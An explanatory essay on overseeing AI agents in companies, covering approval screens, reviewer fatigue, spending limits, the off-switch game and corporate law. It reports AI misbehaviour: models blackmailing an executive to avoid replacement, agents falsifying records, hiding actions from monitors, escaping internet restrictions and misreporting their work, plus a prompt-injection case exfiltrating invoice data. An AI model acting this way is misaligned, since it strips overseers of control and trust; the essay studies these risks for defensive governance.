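AI agents are also harder to review because an action can look harmless on its own and still complete something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

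Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one type of screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
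| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of rearranging the log is less certain, because the range around the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

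The better screens also took longer. With the short description, the retailer's reviewers could get through about 2,650 decisions in 720 minutes and catch roughly 12 of the 50 errors. With the consequence screen, they could get through about 1,300 and catch roughly 10. These estimates assume that people would do as well when errors are rare as they did when half the requests were unsafe, which is doubtful. But they suggest that the retailer should save the slower screen for its riskiest decisions.

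At the other extreme, the reviewers could glance at every decision, with 8.6 seconds for each. In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action worked at a similar pace, about eight seconds each, and still approved 40% of the actions that overreached.

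Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as going too far, but 88% of the people who were asked about every action approved the call, and many of them may have been glad of the help. Only 35% allowed the assistant to read private messages.

Yan also had people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Their blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to review every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later participants to the group with rules without randomising. Still, the rules could do little to protect people who chose "ask" so often, since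 that left the decision until later.

If the retailer's reviewers could block 60% of errors while spending eight seconds on each decision, they would catch 30 of the day's 50 errors, compared with the 17 they catch by ranking. There is reason to doubt they could manage this, because Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, whereas each reviewer would face 2,500 a day with only about 25 errors among them.

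Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. An AI guard scores 125 actions for risk and escalates some or all of them to a person. In one version, that person spots every danger in the first 25 reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of spotting a danger by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalates everything, 57% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 42% when it escalates only the riskiest 64% of actions. This pattern follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and Turan did not test any real reviewers. The simulation shows that sending more decisions to a person can make a company less safe, but a company would have to measure how its own reviewers tire to find the right number.

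Some people also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of such prompts, and Microsoft argues for escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact.

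### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens to review as volume grows. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes per engineer. At this company, as at many others, a colleague normally reviews each change before it becomes part of the product.

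He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer produced 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2. The changes also got larger. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised a developer's output to 1.46 times the earlier level.

The company's number of changes rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but its number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

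People reviewed more code in absolute terms. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that people reviewed rose from roughly 89 to 211, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more repairs in the following two weeks. Perhaps much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. But counts of reversals and repairs can miss security holes, and code that works today may be hard to maintain in two years. The results rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow decline. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its doubling of output may be unusual.

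The evidence from open-source software, which anyone can inspect, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than core members did, whereas core members got faster approval for changes written without AI.

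### Limits, separate duties and logs

Companies have long had ways to control employees without approving everything they do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that several of these can also be applied to AI agents. A company can give each agent only the permissions it needs, stop any one agent from both starting and approving an important action, and keep records. The report is a guide to possible controls and does not test how well they work.

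A spending limit works even if nobody notices the error. If the retailer's software caps refunds at £20,000 a day, a faulty refund agent can lose at most that much each day. But the limit must cover totals as well as single payments. Otherwise, an AI buyer that needs approval for any order above £50,000 could spend £360,000 on robot dogs in eight orders of £45,000.

Limits on kinds of action are harder to enforce than limits on money. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they could do, such as deleting or sending. A simulated ban on one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending the uncertain cases to a person cut that failure rate to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The retailer should therefore rely on hard limits where it can, such as giving the pricing agent no access to the bank account.

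AI agents can also get around permissions by sending requests to one another. Suppose the AI buyer cannot make payments but the AI bookkeeper can. The buyer sends the bookkeeper a request to pay an invoice, and the bookkeeper treats the request as authorised. Reid and colleagues propose checking the original authority again at each important action, and passing on only the permissions the task requires.

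Separating duties also helps here. One AI agent could add new suppliers to the system while another pays them, so that neither can both invent a supplier and pay it. As with AI reviewers, the split is more useful when the agents rely on separate information, so the paying agent should have to match each invoice to a delivery that warehouse staff have recorded.

Random checks and repairs depend on logs, although logs don't prevent mistakes themselves. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each AI agent's actions, the messages it passes on and the context it had at the time. Every running copy needs its own identity and a named person responsible for it. If 400 pricing agents share one login, the retailer may know that one of them made a mistake but not which one or why.

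A reviewer who reads one decision at a time can miss unfair treatment of a group, even with a complete log. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show this with a proof about lending. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the bank has less data on one of them. Its AI system deducts 10 points for uncertainty from applicants with long credit histories and 40 from those with short ones, and approves anyone who still has at least 620. If two applicants both deserve 650, the one with the long history gets 640 and is approved, while the one with the short history gets 610 and is refused. A reviewer who checks that applicants with equal final scores are treated equally will pass every decision. To find the problem, someone has to compare approval rates for the two groups.

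### Delays and automatic halts

Other practices work less well because AI agents differ from employees. Reid and colleagues point out that agents act too fast for people to step in, that one flaw can affect every copy at once, and that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter them. A random check on expenses makes an employee more careful because she could lose her job. When a company runs the same check on an AI agent, it mainly learns what went wrong, unless training has made the agent respond to the chance of being caught.

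Delaying some decisions gives people time to review them before they take effect. The retailer could hold payments to new suppliers for four hours, or hold an email to all its customers until someone has read it. If these actions are already among the 100 riskiest decisions of the day, a reviewer would look at them anyway, so the delay adds no reviewing time and just makes sure that the review happens before the payment or email goes out. Delaying easily reversible decisions, such as changing the price of a jigsaw, would slow the business for little benefit.

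Sometimes even a short delay is too long, and software has to stop the agents itself. Suppose that all 400 pricing agents misread the same file and sell a £20 toy for £2. If each shop sells five an hour, the retailer loses £36,000 an hour, and random checks may take a while to pick up one of the price changes. A program that blocks any price cut of more than half in more than ten shops would stop the error immediately. It would also block a genuine clearance sale, so someone needs to be available to approve it. Simple software can at least detect a mistake that every copy makes, because the totals change suddenly.

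Hossain and colleagues tested a more elaborate automatic stop. Their program tracked where each file's contents had come from, without relying on the AI agent's account, and blocked actions that broke the user's rules or that it couldn't trace. For one AI agent, the share of runs with unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly less legitimate work. The program had clearly written rules and a complete record of events, both of which many companies lack.

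Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting reviewers' workload. A company would track how long decisions wait for approval, how quickly reviewers decide and how many planted errors they catch. If reviewers had more work than they could handle, the company would add reviewers, slow the AI agents down or pause the less important ones. At the retailer, that would mean holding back some AI work once 240 decisions a day needed a proper human check.

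Slowing the AI agents costs money, and the software company in He and colleagues' study instead let people review less of the code. That may have been reasonable if the unreviewed code was low-risk. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of what people no longer review. Reid and colleagues add that companies should leave some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

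## Giving authority to an AI executive and taking it back

Spending limits and random checks deal with bad decisions one at a time. If a chief executive keeps making bad decisions, the board can dismiss her as a last resort. Suppose the toy retailer's directors have given her job to an AI executive, an AI agent that runs the company day to day. They need an equivalent of dismissal that works even if the AI executive has a reason to avoid it.

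### What takes the place of dismissal

The directors have several options and can combine them.

| Measure | At the toy retailer | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The AI executive stops acting | Orders it has placed still stand, and someone has to do its work |
| A different model | Another developer's model takes over | It may share the old model's habits or rely on its misleading notes |
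| Retraining | The developer changes how the model behaves | The change may not carry over to new situations |
| Narrower permissions | The AI executive can place orders of up to £5,000 instead of £50,000 | It may give bad advice or persuade another AI agent to act for it |

Some of these steps are milder than anything a board can easily do to a human chief executive. The directors could take over pricing for a fortnight and then hand it back, whereas a person might resign over that. The retailer rents its model, though, so it can rewrite the instructions but normally needs the developer's help for a deeper change.

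The prospect of dismissal also affects chief executives who never lose their jobs. Fama argues in his paper on agency problems that other employers judge a manager by her record, so bad results lower her future pay. Suppose hiding a bad quarter would earn her a £100,000 bonus, but getting caught would cost her £2 million in future earnings. If the chance of getting caught is above 5%, she would lose money on average by hiding it.

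An AI executive has no salary to lose and no next job to worry about. Its developer has a reputation to protect and may retrain the model if enough customers complain, but one toy retailer has little influence over that decision. The developer could instead train the model to treat replacement as a loss. This might restore the deterrent effect of dismissal, but it would also give the model a reason to hide bad results, as a manager who fears for her job may do.

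A board would rather have an AI executive that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, replacement or shutdown by the people entitled to order it. Corrigibility is hard to combine with having any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

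### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI system would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a system considering an action has three choices. It can act immediately, which includes disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. The system aims to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

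Suppose the AI executive could buy a bankrupt rival's stock of wooden trains. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the deal is worth 10 to the company and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20, in tens of thousands of pounds. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a director who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

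Deferring is best because the director lets the deal go ahead only if it is good. The AI executive expects her to stop it four times in ten, but has no reason to prevent this, because in those cases the deal would lose the company 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the director decided by tossing a coin, her decision would carry no information about the deal, and deferring would be worth −1.

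Real directors make mistakes. Suppose she is wrong at a rate of *e*, whether the deal is good or bad. She approves a good deal with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

Asking her is better than doing nothing as long as *e*, the probability that she is wrong, is below 6/14, or about 0.43.

If the AI executive is better at finding deals, and the odds are 0.9 and 0.1, acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*. Deferring is then better only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. In general, the limit on *e* is *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the expected gain from good deals (here 9) and *L* is the expected loss from bad ones (here 2). At odds of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. A director who is a useful check on a mediocre AI executive can therefore become a hindrance to a good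 one, even if her error rate stays the same.

People also make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. With the best approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, volunteers blocked 14.2% of safe requests and approved 24.2% of unsafe ones. Deferring to a director who made mistakes at these rates would be worth 9 × 0.858 − 2 × 0.242, or about 7.2, only slightly more than the 7 from acting.

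The original model assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any beliefs the AI system might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the system's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the players can't see everything. A careful director who hasn't seen the warehouse figures may block a deal that those figures would justify, so an AI executive that has seen them has less reason to wait for her. But she may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the rival's trains failed a safety test, so an off switch is useful even if the AI executive knows exactly what the company wants.

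All of this depends on the AI executive trying to do what is good for the company. Suppose that it cares only about making deals, and values the trains at 10 whether or not they sell. Acting is then worth 10 to it, while deferring to a perfect director is worth only 6, because she blocks the deal four times in ten. It would do better by disabling the switch, even though the director makes no mistakes.

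An AI system that aims at the right thing can also stop deferring once it is sure what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system with no uncertainty left will defer only to a person who never errs. They don't think this is always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a wrongly confident AI executive would also refuse to let the directors switch it off. The game shows that an AI system could have a good reason to accept shutdown, but nobody has shown that today's models accept it for that reason.

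### Gaps in the instructions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that instructions telling an AI system what to aim for will nearly always leave something out. They compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. An enforceable contract that specified the right reward for every action in every situation would solve the principal-agent problem. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can think of everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

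People fill many gaps in a contract without noticing. If a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the buyer doesn't expect to pay for rotten ones, even if the contract never mentions rot. Law and custom supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Today's language models have read a great deal about law and custom, so they are probably much better at working out the missing term than the systems of 2018 were, but they still might not act on it.

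Suppose the toy retailer's directors tell the AI executive to raise profit by 10% this year without breaking the law. It closes the repair service, which loses money. The founder had promised to mend any toy for life, but nobody wrote that down. The directors can add an instruction about repairs, but their instructions will still have other gaps. Their power to overrule or replace the AI executive protects the company when they have forgotten to include something. They can also leave gaps deliberately, as people do when they expect to renegotiate a contract once they know more, and tell the AI executive to refer anything new to them.

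An AI system is supposed to share its designer's goal, but one trained on a flawed version of that goal can come into conflict with the people who want to correct the flaw. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that if a system predicts that people will rewrite its goal, it may withhold information to stop them. So the flaw that makes directors want to replace an AI executive may also give it a reason to resist.

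### Models that faced replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested whether 16 leading models from several developers would resist in this way. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company. In the main version, the model had a harmless business goal and learned from the emails that the company would replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goal. The emails also contained compromising information about the executive responsible for the replacement.

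Most of the models used this information for blackmail at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the prompt slightly. Some models misbehaved when the only threat was replacement by a better model with the same goal, and some when they had a conflict of goals but faced no replacement. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Direct instructions against this behaviour often failed to prevent it.

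The set-up was artificial. The emails implied that others had already tried to persuade the executive and that the rest of the board was out of reach, so harmful action seemed the only way to protect the goal. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical methods when they had any, and that it knew of no case of such harmful action in real use. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI executive would blackmail its directors, but they show that the models' safety training could fail when replacement threatened a model's goal. Tests might also understate the problem, since Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

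Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic has since reduced this behaviour. They think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, so in an unfamiliar role the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

Their first remedy was to train a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted a similar temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI system advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well even though it was less like the test.

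Good test results are more reassuring when the model was trained on examples less like the test, because a model can learn to pass a test without becoming more trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A retailer choosing an AI executive may have only the developer's test results, so it should ask how closely the training resembled the test.

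Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more on one test when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is one result for an older model, but companies do give their AI managers other names, such as Seymour Cash and Luna, so a careful retailer would test its AI executive under the name it will use.

Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found AI agents altering records and hiding a code change in simulated deployments. This behaviour may worry a board more than blackmail, which at least alerts a director that something is wrong. A director who reads a falsified record may see no reason to replace anybody.

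### How much control people should keep

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face take the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code without limits set by its users. After comparing the benefits and risks of AI agents at different levels of autonomy, they conclude that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different systems.

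Risks grow with autonomy, but the benefits may grow too, so the increase in risk alone doesn't show where to stop. A ban on full autonomy needs a further premise. The most plausible one is that some mistakes are irreversible, and that keeping a person able to intervene is a small burden by comparison. This is convincing for missiles but much less so for selling toys. It also supports keeping an off switch more than it supports approving every order. The toy retailer could let its AI executive set prices all year without asking anyone, and still be able to remove it in a minute.

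Under its constitution, Claude should not undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development. Training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people can't yet reliably check. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Claude is supposed to accept oversight even when it is confident in its own judgment. It may object, or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not deceive the people overseeing it or resist shutdown.

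Oversight is like insurance. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the retailer's AI executive has good values. If it does, oversight costs the company £1 million because the directors sometimes wrongly overrule it. If it has bad values and nobody can stop it, the company loses £200 million. Oversight then costs £0.99 million on average. It prevents an average loss of £2 million if the directors always catch a bad AI executive, but only £1 million, barely more than its cost, if they catch it half the time. The argument for oversight is therefore strong when the possible damage is large and the overseers are competent, and weak when they approve whatever they see.

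The same figures can be used to argue for wider autonomy. If years of good behaviour raise the chance of good values to 99.9%, oversight costs about £1 million but prevents an average loss of at most £200,000. In the constitution, Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. The retailer already treats its human buyers this way, and might raise a buyer's £50,000 limit after a few good seasons. The argument depends on how much a good record can prove about an AI's values.

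### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI executive fails at some unknown rate *p*, and the directors have checked *n* of its decisions without finding a failure. If the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is approximately

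*p* = 3/*n*.

After 300 decisions without a failure, the directors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. They need 30,000 such decisions to lower that limit to one in 10,000. One failure in *n* decisions raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

This much checking is manageable for routine work. The retailer's two reviewers can check 240 decisions a day, so 30,000 checks would take them 125 working days. If they notice only 80% of errors, the limit becomes 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, and they need 37,500 clean checks to reach the same limit of one in 10,000. But an AI executive that buys two companies a year will have made only 20 purchases after a decade. Even if all of them went well, the directors couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 14%, or one purchase in seven.

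The calculation also assumes that the checked decisions are independent of one another and representative of the decisions to come. Neither assumption is likely to be fully true. If 400 copies of a pricing agent read the same file correctly, the directors have learned much less than they would from 400 separate successes. A clean record from February is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas. And if a model behaves better when its inputs look like a test, a clean test record doesn't represent its ordinary work. A new model has no record of its own, even if it has the old one's name.

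A more fundamental problem is that some failures happen only when the AI has an opportunity. An AI executive that can spend £5,000 may have no use for a deception that would pay off at £5 million, so even a long record at the lower limit puts no bound on its behaviour at the higher one. The retailer could partly address this by raising the limit in small steps and starting a new count of orders at each one. After 3,000 orders of up to £5,000 without a failure, the plausible failure rate is below 0.1%, so the average loss is at most £5 an order. Doubling the limit would double this to £10, as long as larger orders don't fail more often. The new count would test that assumption while the retailer could still afford the mistakes.

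### Two decisions to stop at OpenAI

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggested a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

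On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got round its internet restrictions. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. They could have stopped it at any time, but they were slow to act because they had relied on the automatic stop and, when it didn't trigger, were unsure whether the run should be stopped at all.

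OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It also gave up training the model involved, although that model's reward signal already penalised what the agent had done. This is an example of why retraining may not be enough.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had earlier found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which would leave people unable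 to stop those actions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and in some tests misreported what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement, which was that the model was less inclined to give up when a task got hard. A board would want that persistence in an AI executive, but would also want the executive to stop and ask when the only way forward exceeded its authority.

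In both decisions, people used their power to stop even though stopping was expensive. Help Net Security reports that the security work had already caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. But OpenAI was not removing a system that ran the company. It lost time on future models, while its managers stayed in their posts and customers could keep using the models it had already released.

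### When nobody else can run the company

The toy retailer would be in a weaker position if its AI executive had run everything for three years. By then the human buyers would have left, the suppliers' details would be in the AI executive's notes, and nobody would remember how to plan for Christmas. The directors would still have the right to dismiss the AI executive, but the shops would run out of toys if they did.

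Suppose that replacing an AI executive would cause three weeks of disruption, at a cost of £6 million. On financial grounds alone, the directors should keep it even if it will waste £5 million over its remaining time in charge. If they pay £200,000 a year to keep a second AI system ready and a few people in practice, and this reduces the cost of a changeover to £300,000, they can afford to replace the AI executive over a much smaller problem. Without that preparation, even an AI executive that would accept being replaced is secure in its job, because replacing it costs too much.

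*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol that is meant to make companies consider this before they automate a job. The protocol, from Santander's AI laboratory, has five gates. At the first, the company checks whether automation brings a net benefit of at least 15%. At the others, it scores four risks from 0 to 1: losing knowledge that nobody has written down, becoming less able to recover from failures, having to restore human oversight if regulators demand it, and losing trust. If any risk scores 0.70 or more, a person keeps some or all of the job. If every score is lower, the company takes a weighted average, and a person must supervise the AI if the result is 0.60 or more.

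The four risks make a good checklist, but the numbers aren't a usable rule. Suppose the retailer gives the chief executive's job scores of 0.65, 0.61, 0.50 and 0.60, in that order. With the paper's weights, the average is just under 0.59, and the protocol recommends automating the job. If someone raises the third score to 0.55, the average passes 0.60 and the AI executive needs a human supervisor. The weights came from a consensus within the laboratory, and the examples are stylised jobs. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that results decided by the average are sensitive to the weights, and expect other industries to choose their own. They have not shown that companies that follow the protocol do better.

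It is also too lenient about dependence. One of the paper's examples is a loan-approval job with no manual fallback, poor detection of new threats and three other systems that rely on it. The job scores about 0.61 for loss of resilience, which passes that gate. The protocol then assumes that this risk falls by 0.02 a year because AI becomes more reliable, although the paper warns that manual fallbacks deteriorate as automation spreads. A separate warning appears when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, but a single human step required by a regulator cancels it, even if the person approves everything without reading it.

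The directors would learn more from a drill than from a score. On a quiet day, they could switch off the AI executive without warning and have the standby system and a few employees run the company for a day. They would find out whether anyone else could log in to the payment system and how many of the 400 shops received their deliveries.

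## Which roles the law reserves for people

In many places, company law does not let an AI system sit on a board, so the directors who order that drill have to be people. The law is much less strict about who does the company's work. The toy retailer could leave nearly every decision to its AI executive and still comply, as long as people hold a few posts.

### Who may be a director

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being, which excludes companies as well as software. Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template drafted by a committee that the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020) describes. The template refers to "individuals". Massachusetts has adopted this wording in its statute, the Massachusetts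 General Court's *Number and election of directors*, which calls for a board of "1 or more individuals".

British law is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only "at least one director who is a natural person". According to the Act's official notes, any legal person can fill the other seats, including another company. Software is not a legal person, so the toy retailer couldn't appoint its AI executive as a director. But it could appoint a second company whose own director always votes as the AI executive recommends. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) explains that Britain didn't restrict corporate directors at all before the 2006 Act.

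Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 requiring all directors to be natural persons, but the government has not brought it into force. The current plan, in Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, would still allow a corporate director if it was a British entity and everyone on its own board was human. The plan, updated in August 2026, gives no start date, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* also describes the timing as unclear. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity.

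A British company continues to exist if its last human director resigns or dies. Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director* explains that the company is then in breach of section 155, and the government can order it to appoint a human director. If it ignores the order, the company and its defaulting officers commit an offence. An AI executive could presumably keep the business running in the meantime.

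Nevada is stricter than Delaware about who can be a corporate officer. Its statute provides that "all officers must be natural persons", so an AI system could not be chief executive of a Nevada corporation. Delaware's section on officers contains no such rule and leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or the board. It does refer to the "person" who holds an office, and a court might decide that software doesn't qualify. A Delaware company could easily avoid that dispute by appointing a human who lets an AI system do the work.

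### What the board can hand over

Officers' work is easier to delegate than the board's own duties. Delaware law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and "under the direction of" allows officers, employees and software to do nearly everything. The retailer's AI executive could choose the toys, negotiate with suppliers and set prices under a general instruction from the directors.

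The full board must make some decisions itself. It can delegate much of its authority to a committee, but only directors can sit on one. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws, or recommend a merger to shareholders if the statute requires them to vote on it. An AI executive could find the merger partner, work out the price and write the board paper, but the directors would still have to vote. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the law lets an AI system propose and carry out the largest decisions, but not ratify them.

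A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can transfer some of the board's powers, but the statute allows this only if the recipient is a "person or persons", and an AI system is not a person.

### Directors who rely on AI

A director is a fiduciary, which Lumen Learning's textbook defines as someone who holds power for another's benefit. Directors owe the company care and loyalty, but the duty of care does not require them to check everything themselves. Under the Delaware Code, they are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers or employees, or outside experts chosen with reasonable care.

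It is uncertain how far this protects a director who relies on an AI system. A forecast from the AI executive does not come from an officer, an employee or any other "person". It might count as a company record, and relying on it would be safer if a human finance director checked it and presented it as her own report. A cautious board would ask for that, but she might check it no more carefully than the reviewers did in the experiments on automation bias.

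In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known Delaware case on careless approval, the state's Supreme Court held directors liable for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, without properly informing themselves about its value. A board that approved a merger proposed by an AI executive after reading only a one-page summary might look similarly careless. But Delaware responded to the case by allowing companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies do so.

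Under a separate group of cases, named after *Caremark* (1996), directors can be liable for failing in bad faith to monitor the company. *Caremark* concerned a healthcare company that had paid large sums over illegal payments to doctors. Directors act in bad faith if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. The standard is low, so directors who try honestly but monitor badly will usually escape liability.

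*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows where the limit is. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Toy safety is about as central to a toy retailer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If the retailer's AI executive handles every safety complaint and the directors never ask about them, the directors are in roughly the position that the Blue Bell shareholder described. If they receive a monthly safety report and act on it, they are probably safe from liability, even if the AI executive has left something out of the report.

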